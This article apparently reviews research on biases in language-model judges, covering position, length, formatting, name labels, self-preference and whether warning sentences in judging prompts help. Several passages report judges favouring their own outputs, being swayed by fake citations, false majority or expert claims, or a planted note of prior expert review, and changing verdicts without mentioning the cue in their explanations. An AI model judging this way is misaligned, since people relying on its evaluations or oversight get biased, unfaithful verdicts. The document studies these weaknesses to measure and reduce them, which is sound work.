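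Statistical corrections can also go too far. When Hu and colleagues applied a standard length adjustment to GPT-4's verdicts, the concise answers' win rate rose from 16% to 35%, although it was only 11% when people judged them.

Overcorrection would be especially harmful in training. Longer responses after training don't prove that the judge was biased. Hu and colleagues examined a 70-billion-parameter model whose responses became about 45% longer after DPO training. Its win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points against a fixed set of reference answers, and by 7.0 points against references similar in length to its own responses. Most of the improvement therefore remained when length gave the model little advantage. Counting the whole gain as length bias would have discouraged a real improvement.

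### Formatting is a separate problem

Judges can also favour headings, bullet points and bold text. The MT-Bench prompt has sentences on order, length and names but none specifically on formatting, though its general request to be objective might cover it.

Heavily formatted answers are often long. Borisov and colleagues report that chatbots asked for a single line of code may add headings, explanations and duplicate code blocks. A judge that favors headings will therefore seem to favor length, and telling it to ignore length may not change its preference for headings.

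Formatting can also be useful. Numbered steps make the kettle instructions easier to follow, but a heading above a one-word answer is clutter. Formatting is easier to study than length because an experimenter can usually add or remove it without changing the words.

Zhou and colleagues tested formatting by rewriting the worse response to look more attractive and the better one to look plainer. To limit the influence of length, they began with pairs in which the worse response was at most twice as long as the better one, which still allows a considerable difference. Their example puts the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 in bold under the heading "Analysis Summary", but it also adds the words "After careful calculation". A judge might be responding to the confident wording as much as to the bold text.

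The table shows the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong in the tests of length and formatting.

| Judge | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Auto-J | 73.8% | 61.9% |

The two tests used different pairs, so small differences between the columns mean little. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about twice as sensitive to formatting as to length, while o4-mini showed the opposite pattern. A judge that does well on one test can still do badly on the other, so a team that adds an instruction about length should also check whether formatting sways its judge.

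Zhou and colleagues also tested seven reward models, which give each response a numerical score and are widely used in training. Six of them lost more correct verdicts because of formatting than because of length. Reward models learn what to favour from examples of preferred responses and do not receive a written judging prompt, so their biases have to be reduced through the training data or method.

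## Does telling the judge not to favour names do anything?

The MT-Bench sentence "Do not favor certain names of the assistants" could be aimed at label bias, identity bias or self-preference. None of the studies discussed here compares the same judge with and without the sentence, so its effect is unknown. They do show that labels and model names can change verdicts. They also show that judges often favour their own answers even when they see no names, which an instruction about names is unlikely to prevent.

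### Neutral labels

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" affect judges' verdicts. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Three judges compared each pair in both orders, once with the original names and once with new ones.

| Judge | Names | Consistency | Favours first slot | Favours second slot | Errors |
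|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Original | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | New | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | New | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | Original | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | New | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Claude-v1 favoured the first slot on 60 of the 80 questions under the original names but on only 9 under the new ones. The researchers concluded that it was biased towards the name "Assistant A". Under the new names it favoured the second slot more often than the first, on 23 questions. If each new name stayed with one slot, as the old ones did, this could be a preference for either the second position or the second new name.

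The prompt in both conditions told the judges not to favour names, so the instruction did not stop Claude-v1 from favouring "Assistant A". It may have helped a little, but Claude-v1 still favoured the first slot on 60 of 80 questions, so the instruction can have prevented this on at most 20 more.

GPT-4's results barely changed, which suggests that its bias came from position. It either had no label bias to begin with or was following the instruction.

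Labels can also matter a great deal when they carry meaning. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 pick the winners of 1,300 online debates. The side arguing for the motion (Pro) had won half of them, and the side arguing against it (Con) the other half. In one test, the prompt always listed Con second. GPT-3.5 picked Con 53% of the time when the sides were called A and B, and 76% of the time when they were called 1 and −1.

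Swapping the labels between the sides confirmed that GPT-3.5 preferred B to A and −1 to 1, but it had no significant preference between P and C. The prompt contained no instruction about names. The best labels also depended on the judge. On debates with the original mix of winners, 1 and −1 gave GPT-3.5 its lowest accuracy (72%) but GPT-4 its highest (86%).

For some judges, the labels hardly matter. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had a small model that can read images choose the best of three or four pictures for each of 300 prompts, in three different orders. It chose the first picture in 48.8% of calls when the labels were letters (chance would give 27.8%) and in 51.8% when they were two-character codes unrelated to the order. This judge favoured the position itself, so an instruction about labels would not have addressed its bias. In Padolsey's tests on pairs of text options, by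 contrast, neutral codes reduced the preference for the second option.

If a judge's verdicts follow the labels, choosing different labels may help more than a sentence that asks the judge to ignore them.

### Names of real models

Two early studies of identity bias, or "compassion fade", gave unclear results.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 models judge pairs of answers to 50 questions, first under aliases such as "System Star" and then under the models' real names. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 still chose the same position on 23% of pairs with aliases and 79% with real names. If the names moved with the answers, a judge that simply trusted famous models should have done this less often with real names, because it would have picked the same model in both orders. So the names disrupted GPT-4's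 judgments, but not in the way that a bias towards famous models would.

GPT-4's preference for its own answers fell from 78% to 6% when it saw real names. Koo and colleagues point out that the rise in position bias could explain the drop. Their random baseline of 24% suggests that they counted only pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders. With real names, at most about 21% of all pairs had the same winner in both orders, so few pairs could show a stable preference for any model. The researchers also acknowledge that random names might have had a similar effect.

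*Justice or Prejudice?* tested six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 439 pairs. The judges kept their original verdicts on 84% to 88% of pairs when the researchers revealed the names of the models being compared, and on 86% to 93% when the researchers only repeated the prompt. Depending on the judge, the share of changed verdicts was zero to six percentage points higher with names revealed than with the prompt repeated. These figures do not show whether the changed verdicts favoured the better-known model.

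The paper recommends telling judges to ignore the identity of whoever they are evaluating. This probably works only if the judge detects when identity might influence it. When the researchers asked models to find biases in judging prompts, GPT-4-Turbo identified the bias from revealed model names in 48% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 96%.

But a judge can notice a bias and still be swayed by it. Claude 3.5 identified the bias in 92% of the cases where a prompt cited a majority opinion. In the main experiment, adding such an opinion changed 39% of its verdicts, more than for any other judge.

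### What happens when the names are false?

When the true names are shown, a judge might prefer "Claude" because of the name or because of the writing, and swapping the names helps separate the two. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. The same models then chose the best of the three posts for each title, with no names, true names or swapped names.

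The table shows how often each judge chose its own posts, depending on the name the posts carried. A dash means the paper's text gives no clear figure.

| Judge | No name | "ChatGPT" | "Claude" | "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | – | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 54% | 60% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | – | 51% | 11% |

Gemini chose its own posts much less often when they carried its own name, and slightly more often when they carried Claude's. The other two judges also chose their own posts less often when these carried Gemini's name. The pattern looks more like a shared bias based on the three models' reputations than like self-preference.

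Saraf and colleagues write that the judges favoured posts they believed to be their own, but Gemini did the opposite. They also report shifts of up to 50 percentage points, although the largest they specify is about 40. Either way, the exact sizes are uncertain because the study used only ten titles.

When the same judges rated each post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness, the names moved the ratings by at most 12 points out of 100. Ratings and choices can differ this much because a small change in how good a post seems is enough to change which one wins. Tripathi and colleagues found a similar difference between scores and pairwise verdicts for features such as an assertive tone.

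### "Your own" and "another language model"

A prompt can also reveal authorship without naming any model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on material that has no writing style. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, which described things such as events and characters in one sentence each. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

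For each judge, the researchers paired its own selections with other models' selections that the judge had rated about equally when it saw no label. They then showed the judge every selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as from "another language model", so one of the two labels was always false. The prompts did not tell the judge to disregard authorship.

The "your own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "another language model" label. The true author made no significant difference. All ten judges rated selections higher under the "your own" label, but for different reasons:

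| Judge | "Your own", compared with no label | "Another language model", compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to work labelled as someone else's. Averaged over all ten judges, the label "your own" raised scores by about 0.15 points and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28, so most of the gap came from penalising others' work. Telling judges not to favour their own work would address only the smaller part.

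In a pairwise comparison, a penalty on both responses would largely cancel out. The risk is greatest when the two responses have different labels, for example when a model compares its own draft with another model's and the prompt identifies which is which.

Chae and colleagues found a weaker effect on research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a common style. The "your own" label raised judges' overall rating by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised the ratings for novelty and excitement, but lowered the rating for feasibility by about 0.1.

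### Self-preference without names

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that LLM judges and human raters gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers considered the data too limited to establish self-preference, partly because the judges also favoured some other models.

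Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had far more data. Eight recent models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared the rank that an answer got from its own author with the average rank it got from the other seven judges:

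$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

Here $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 as the best. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. Answer quality alone does not raise the bias, because all eight judges rank the same text.

The average was +1.22 positions, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The first two columns of the table are calculated from the published average ranks and win rates, so they are approximate.

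| Judge | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

Win rates alone would lead to very different conclusions about bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also rated its answers best. Its bias could not have been much larger, because an answer that others rank second can rise by only one place. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 19% of comparisons, but still ranked it slightly higher than the other judges did.

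Scores can also mislead, and for a pairwise judge they matter less than the ranking. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competition because it marked other models' answers even more strictly.

Ansari and colleagues tested the effect of names by repeating the ranking on 200 of the questions with every answer's author shown. Showing the names reduced the average bias by about 8%, from +1.240 positions to +1.15 (a change of −0.094), and every judge still favoured its own answers.

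The instructions for the blinded judges also included a line similar to the MT-Bench sentence: "do not infer or identify which model produced a candidate". The judges still favoured their own answers, so the line did not remove the bias. The line may have reduced the bias, but the researchers did not test blinded judges without it.

One weakness of the study is that it treats the other judges' opinion as the standard. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete when the paper came out. If GPT-5.6 Sol recognises merits in its own answers that the other seven models miss, part of its measured bias is good judgment. That seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because all eight models would have to be better than their peers at seeing the merits of their own answers.

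### Why do names matter so much in some studies and so little in another?

Choices shifted by tens of percentage points in the false-name experiments, while the true names in the medical study shifted the bias by less than a tenth of a position. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

Suppose the name "Claude" moves an answer up by two places with every judge, including Claude. The medical study's measure, $D_j$, stays the same because the rank Claude gives its own answer and the average rank the other judges give it both improve by two. The measure therefore cannot detect the effect of a reputation that all judges share.

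In the blog-post experiment, for example, Claude chose its own posts 13 percentage points more often when true names appeared, which Saraf and colleagues describe as stronger self-preference. But ChatGPT also chose Claude's posts 11 points more often, so most of the increase could be a shared response to Claude's name.

Names can even reduce self-preference, as they did for Gemini. Without names, Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time, while the other judges chose them only 7% to 12% of the time. With true names, Gemini chose its own posts 11% of the time, much closer to the other judges' 0% and 1%.

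The label "your own selection" is also more direct than a model name, which a judge must first recognise as its own. It may not do so reliably, since much of its training data predates its release. A judge that does recognise its name might compensate for possible bias by marking itself down. Either possibility could explain why the names in the medical study had so little effect.

Chae and colleagues and Ansari and colleagues also disagree about what happens without labels. In the story experiment, seven of the ten judges initially seemed to prefer their own selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

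This does not prove that self-preference is always an artefact. When the researchers kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to vary between them, the average effect could have been anywhere from −0.08 to +0.44 points, and the judges differed widely. More importantly, the selections contained only sentences someone else had written, whereas the medical answers gave a judge much more to prefer because they contained each model's own wording, organisation and clinical opinions.

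### What hiding the names can and cannot do

A simple way to think about the difference is to split a judge's score for a response into three parts:

$$s = q + t + n$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the response, $t$ is how much the judge's own tastes and beliefs add to or subtract from its score, and $n$ is the effect of the name. Blinding makes $n$ the same for every response, so $n$ cannot affect which one wins. An instruction to ignore names would do the same if the judge followed it perfectly, but neither blinding nor the instruction changes $t$.

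For example, suppose a model believes that one drug is the best first treatment for an infection, while most guidelines recommend another. It will recommend that drug when it writes an answer, and it will consider the recommendation correct when it judges the answer, even if it doesn't know that it wrote it. Telling it to ignore the author won't help, because its judgment doesn't depend on who the author is.

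Style can work in the same way. Chae and colleagues discuss earlier research that attributes self-preference to familiarity, meaning that judges favour text they can easily predict, which usually includes their own. Another explanation is that a judge recognises its own work and then favours it. An instruction not to guess the author might help if recognition is the cause, but not if familiarity is.

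Blinding can also leave clues about which model produced an output. Seo notes that generated images keep a recognisable style after the names are removed. The story selections contained no text by the models, yet a simple statistical classifier correctly identified which of the ten models had made a selection in 51% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. A response may also contain the model's name, for example where the model introduces itself as ChatGPT, so effective blinding has to cover the text as well as the labels.

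Still, blinding is a better defence against identity bias than an instruction, because a judge cannot react to a name it never sees. The MT-Bench prompt already hides the models' names, so its sentence about names is useful only if it reduces label bias or stops a judge from acting on clues to authorship in the responses. Such an instruction could matter more when authorship is hard to hide, as in self-refinement, where a model reviews and improves its own drafts and may be able to infer from the process that they are its own.

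Experimenters should test the sentence's effect on label bias and identity bias separately, running each test with and without it. For label bias, they could swap "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" independently of position and compare how often the verdict changes. For identity bias, they could attach true and false model names to the same responses. Saraf and colleagues' design would need only one more condition, in which the judge sees the same false names and is told to disregard them.

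## Which bias warnings work, and why do others fail?

Warnings have worked best against claims added to the text, such as fake citations and invented majority opinions. In the same experiments, warnings about order, length and formatting had little effect. One reason may be that a judge can ignore a citation and check the claim it supposedly supports, but has no similar way to ignore order, though this doesn't explain every result.

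### Seven warnings and three judges

Yin and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) and Gemma 4 26B on 500 cases for each of seven biases. They ran each judge on the cases with the standard prompt and with a warning about the bias being tested. They measured order bias by consistency in a swap test, and the other biases by accuracy on cases where the misleading feature always favours the wrong answer.

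| Warning about | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |
| Confident language | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Majority claims | 95.4% → 96.8% | 88.4% → 89.0% | 90.2% → 95.8% |
| Positive tone | 86.4% → 90.8% | 86.2% → 86.0% | 78.9% → 81.2% |
| Order | 87.4% → 85.6% | 80.0% → 83.9% | 83.7% → 86.4% |
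| Length | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| Formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |

The 95% margin of error for a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{500} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{500}}$$

The margin is about 4 points for Claude's result on citations and 5 points for gpt-oss's result on order. Seven of the 21 changes exceed their margins, and all seven are improvements: three for citations, two for confident language, Gemma's for majority claims and Claude's for positive tone. By chance alone, about one of the 21 would exceed its margin. None of the changes for order, length or formatting does.

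The true margins of error are probably smaller, because the judges saw the same cases both times. For example, the order warning made gpt-oss consistent on about 20 more pairs. That gain would be unlikely to be chance if the warning changed the result on fewer than about 100 pairs, but the paper does not report how many changed.

Some warnings had few errors to correct. Claude was already right in 99% of the cases with confident language. The warning about confident language cut the other two judges' errors by half or nearly half, about as much as the citation warning did. But a shortage of errors cannot explain why the length warning did not help Gemma, which was wrong in almost a quarter of the length cases.

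The standard prompt already asked for objectivity, so the gains on citations suggest that describing the specific problem can help more than a general instruction.

Claude made 106 errors with the standard prompt. The warning fixed 62 of them but must also have caused three new ones, since the total fell by 59. The warning seems to have helped much more than it hurt, but the test cannot rule out overcorrection because only the wrong answers had citations.

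The answers also sometimes differed in more than their citations. According to the paper's appendix, a model rewrote the correct answers in a casual or hedged style. One of them says that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, then adds "not totally sure though". The citation warning tells the judge not to penalise an answer for sounding unsure, so some of its effect may be unrelated to citations.

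### Majority and expert claims

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) report that warnings reduced bias by "up to 19%". The largest reduction was in bias from false majority claims, on one of their two datasets. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and two DeepSeek reasoning models with a single system prompt that warned about popular opinion, experts, position and irrelevant details.

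One dataset, Truthy-DPO, contains pairs of responses, one of which people had marked as better, and the other contains ten-option chemistry questions. The researchers added claims that a majority or an expert supported a wrong answer, then tried three remedies. The table shows the five judges' average accuracy.

| Claim | Dataset | No claim | Claim only | With warning | With self-reflection | With worked examples |
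|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Truthy-DPO | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Majority | Chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Expert | Truthy-DPO | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Expert | Chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

The 19% is the rise from 47% to 66% in the first row, and the paper's other headline figure for warnings, 14%, is the rise from 39% to 53% in the last row. In both cases the warning restored almost all the accuracy lost because of the claim. In the other two rows the claim caused little or no loss of accuracy on average, so there was almost none for the warning to restore.

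The warning about position, by contrast, had little effect. The system prompt told judges to pay equal attention to every option and to "shuffle the order mentally if needed". On Truthy-DPO, average accuracy fell from 70% to 68% when the better response came first and stayed at 74% when it came second. On the chemistry questions, accuracy rose from 50% to 52% when the right answer came first and from 42% to 43% when it came last, so the warning did not reduce the eight-point gap between the two positions.

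These small changes are hard to distinguish from noise. Even without a misleading feature, average accuracy on the chemistry questions ranged from 47% to 55% across the paper's four experiments. The paper reports two different baseline accuracies for DeepSeek-V3 on Truthy-DPO pairs with the better response first: 69% in the test of the warning and 59% in the main position test. If the main test's figures are right for all five judges, the two-point fall becomes a gain of about one point.

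Warnings had almost no effect in a smaller test reported in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The test used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and datasets that Yin and colleagues later reused for four of the biases they studied. Telling the judge to avoid specific biases changed its score from 56.2% to 57.6% for length, 53.4% to 55.8% for order, 65.6% to 66.4% for majority claims and 86.1% to 85.6% for positive tone. With 500 cases each, all four changes are well within the margin of error.

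The result on majority claims differs from that of Wang, Lou and colleagues, whose warning raised Llama 3.3's accuracy by 26 points, because a warning can only recover accuracy that the judge has lost. Majority claims had lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy from 68% to 40%, whereas Llama 3.1 was right about 65% of the time on pairs from the same source, with or without a majority claim.

The newer test's scores for majority claims are also oddly high. Yin and colleagues' judges scored 88% to 95% with the standard prompt on a dataset where none of Yang and colleagues' eight judges had reached 67%. Stronger models may explain part of the gap, but the dataset's correct answers are human votes, which are noisy enough to make 95% agreement surprising.

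### Can a judge correct its own verdict?

Yin and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which the judge receives its own verdict with a definition of the bias, reasons step by step about whether the bias influenced that verdict, and then decides again. This improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss on order bias, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%.

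The second pass helped where the warning had failed. Gemma's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6% on length and from 91.2% to 95.6% on formatting. Consistency in the swap test rose by about four points for both Claude and Gemma.

On citations, however, the warning worked better than the second pass for every judge, though only slightly for gpt-oss. Claude's second pass fixed 28 of its 106 errors, fewer than half as many as the warning. The critique often identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased.

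One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. Claude, acting as the judge, chose the answer saying that the paper documented a link with vaccination. In its critique, Claude noted that the research was fraudulent but decided that its verdict rested on the answer's relevance to the question, not on the authority of the citation. It checked its verdict for bias when it should have checked whether the verdict was correct. The prompt may have made this more likely, because it included an instruction to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased.

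For Claude, naming the bias in the critique seems to help with length but not with order. On order, consistency was 93.2% with a general critique asking about "any systematic bias" and 92.6% with the specific critique in that comparison. On length, it was 94.8% with the general critique and 98.6% with the specific one, compared with 94.0% for the standard prompt.

A critique can also help by supplying an analysis of the two answers. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model to detect biased verdicts and gave its output to GPT-4o. On the length test, GPT-4o's accuracy was 71.6% without help, 76.4% when it saw only whether the detector had found bias, and 91.2% when it also saw the detector's reasoning, which compares the answers in detail. The detector was less reliable with newer judges, and in Yin and colleagues' tests, using it as the critic lowered Gemma's consistency from 83.7% to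 60.4%.

Wang, Lou and colleagues tested a much simpler form of self-reflection, in which two sentences in the system prompt told the judge to check its reasoning for bias and adjust if it found any. With majority claims on the chemistry questions, accuracy was 58% with this instruction, compared with 50% when there was no claim. The instruction may have helped the judges solve chemistry problems, since there was no lost accuracy to recover. Reasoning before the verdict was also the best single strategy for three judges in Soumik's recent tests on LLMBar.

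The worked examples produced the highest scores on Truthy-DPO, but the scores are suspicious. With examples, the judges scored 10 points higher on pairs with a false majority claim than on pairs with no claim, and 13 points higher on pairs with a false expert claim. In the examples that the paper prints, the majority or the expert is always wrong, as in the test. The judges may have learned to vote against whatever the claim supported.

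The position results support this suspicion. On the same dataset, worked examples about position lowered accuracy by five points whichever slot held the better response, so examples did not make the judges better in general. A test with some true claims would show whether the judges had learned to ignore the claims or to choose against them.

### Rules that improve judging

A warning can also help by giving the judge better criteria, as the three LLMBar rules in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* did for GPT-4. The first rule is to prioritize whether a response carries out the instruction. The second is that a response should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. The third is to avoid bias and not let the order of the responses affect the judgment, because both are equally likely to be better.

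Without the rules, the prompt has no instruction about bias, so this is a with-and-without test of a sentence about order, although the other two rules came with it. The results for the six judges, all from 2023, were:

| Judge | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.6% → 91.8% | 77.2% → 83.7% |
| ChatGPT, March version | 53.2% → 56.1% | 47.7% → 49.2% |
| ChatGPT, June version | 56.7% → 63.3% | 41.4% → 40.8% |
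| Llama 2 70B | 75.0% → 73.4% | 41.5% → 45.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 77.2% → 73.7% | 64.9% → 68.8% |
| Falcon 180B | 43.8% → 41.0% | 53.3% → 55.9% |

Consistency rose for three judges and fell for three, with an average gain of half a point. Accuracy rose for five of the six, by three points on average. If the sentence about order had a large and reliable effect, that effect should have shown up in the consistency figures.

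With the rules, GPT-4's accuracy rose most, from 64.2% to 78.7%, on pairs where one response carried out the instruction and the other was a well-written response to a different but similar instruction. On more ordinary pairs, it rose from 93.5% to 95.5%. The rules apparently made GPT-4 less likely to choose a response because it was well written.

Yin and colleagues use the first two rules almost word for word in their warnings about order and majority claims, so any gain from those warnings could come from the rules. This explanation works less well for citations, because the standard prompt and the citation warning both ask for the factually correct answer. The warnings about length and formatting narrowed the criterion to mathematical correctness but did not help.

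### How order enters a verdict

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the representation of every token with information from other tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trace position bias to two parts of this operation, which in simplified form is

$$H = \left[\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{PE}K_{PE}^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \odot M\right]V$$

The model computes the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the tokens. The product of $Q$ and $K$ determines how much each token draws on every other token, $V$ holds the information it draws, and $d$ is the size of the vectors. Token order affects the computation only through the mask $M$ and the position encoding $PE$.

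The attention mask prevents tokens from drawing on later text, so only the second response is processed in light of the other. Position encoding makes the attention weights depend on distance, and the most common method tends to favour nearby text. That should help the second response, which is closer to the verdict. The researchers found signs that the mask tends to favour distant text instead, which may help explain why judges differ in the position they prefer.

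To test this account, they changed the mask and the position encoding so that the model treated the two responses symmetrically, and proved that the order of the responses could no longer affect its output. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, Qwen 1.5 110B had been right 90.0% of the time when the better response came first and 73.0% when it came second. After the change, it was right 86.2% of the time in either order.

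The answer labels can introduce a bias of their own. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and found that many were more likely to produce certain option letters regardless of the content. They model the probability of choosing letter $i$ as

$$P(\text{letter } i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter } i) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option } i)$$

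If a judge has a 60% prior for A and rates two responses as equally good, it will choose A 60% of the time, whichever response is labeled A.

The researchers told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them "fairly and without bias". They measured how much its accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. With the instruction, the standard deviation rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points on one benchmark and from 3.3 to 3.9 on another. When they instead removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen answer, the standard deviation fell to 1.0 and 0.6.

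These were exam questions with four options, but Xu and colleagues got a similar result with score descriptions, where an instruction about order barely changed the bias. The attention weights and the prior for a letter affect the verdict but don't appear in the text, so the judge cannot correct for them.

A model can still learn to give verdicts that depend little on order. Several of the better judges in PRIMEAPE had signed scores close to zero, presumably with ordinary attention. But adding a sentence to the prompt is apparently a poor way to get such verdicts.

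### Does it matter that the judge can see the cue?

A judge can ignore a fake citation and check the claim against its own knowledge. It can't correct for order this way, because the prompt presents the answers in only one order and contains no specific text to ignore. This fits the large gains from warnings about citations, the smaller gains for confident language and the weak results for order.

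But the warnings about length and formatting failed, even though both are also visible. One possible reason is that those two tests used maths problems. In the length test, Yang and colleagues cut the correct answer to its final number, about two tokens, while the wrong answer kept a worked solution averaging 139 tokens. A judge that ignores length still has to solve the problem to tell which number is right, and the warning doesn't help with that. In the citation test, the judge may only need to recall that charging a phone past 100% does no harm.

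A visible cue can also influence a judge's verdict without appearing in its explanation. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment that attached false dates to responses. On a creative-writing benchmark, swapping the 1950 and 2025 labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points towards the response dated 2025, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise reports that judges rarely acknowledged such labels, even when their verdicts changed sharply. Warnings may help by making judges notice such cues, but these experiments show that a judge won't necessarily acknowledge a cue just because it is visible.

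Even finding the right answer may not protect a judge from bias. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. A false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the expert's claimed review.

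Simple countermeasures reduced these reversals but did not eliminate them. They also discarded some cases in which the note would have corrected a mistake. Unlike answer order, a reviewer's opinion can contain useful information, so ignoring it is not always best.

### What would separate the explanations?

Yin and colleagues suggest that models have already learned about these biases but don't use that knowledge unless something draws attention to them. The citation results fit this hypothesis, but the order results don't, because even a judge as strong as Claude became slightly less consistent even though the order warning defines position bias in detail. Information about a bias may help only when the judge also has another way to decide.

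A few results don't fit any of these explanations well. Majority claims are visible to judges, the warning instructed judges in capital letters to ignore them, and gpt-oss was wrong in 11.6% of the cases that contained them. Yet gpt-oss gained only 0.6 points from the warning, compared with 4.4 from the second pass. The general critique also raised Claude's consistency on order by almost six points, although the prompt didn't mention order and Claude couldn't see the other arrangement. More reasoning may have made the verdicts less random, but consistency alone can't show whether noise or bias decreased.

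In the current evidence, the type of bias also varies with the subject matter. Yin and colleagues tested citations and confident language on factual questions, length and formatting on maths problems, and order and majority claims on chatbot conversations. A fairer comparison would test every bias on the same factual pairs. If the order warning still failed while the citation warning worked, the difference would have to come from the biases themselves.

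Mismatched warnings would test the salience hypothesis. Experimenters could warn a judge about length when it compares pairs with fake citations. If this helped as much as the warning about citations, general caution would explain the gain better than awareness of a particular bias. To measure how much the criteria contribute, experimenters could test the first two LLMBar rules alone, the description of the bias alone, and both together.

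The most useful addition to the length and formatting tests would be a condition in which the judge solves the maths problem before seeing the answers, both with and without the warning. If accuracy rose equally with or without it, the earlier failures came mainly from not checking the maths. If the warning helped only after the judge had its own solution, the judge had needed both a warning against favouring the longer or better formatted answer and a way to find the right one.

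## What reduces these biases better than an instruction?

Judging each pair in both orders reduces position bias more reliably than telling the judge to ignore order, because it works whether or not the judge follows instructions. No equally reliable method exists for length bias, formatting bias or self-preference. Having the judge reason, showing it example judgments, using a panel of judges and special training can all help, but a method that makes a judge agree with people more often can leave its biases unchanged or even increase them.

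### Judging both orders

The two calls of a swap test can reduce position bias as well as measure it. Suppose response X comes first in the first call and response Y comes first in the second. A program then converts each verdict about the slots into a verdict about X and Y.

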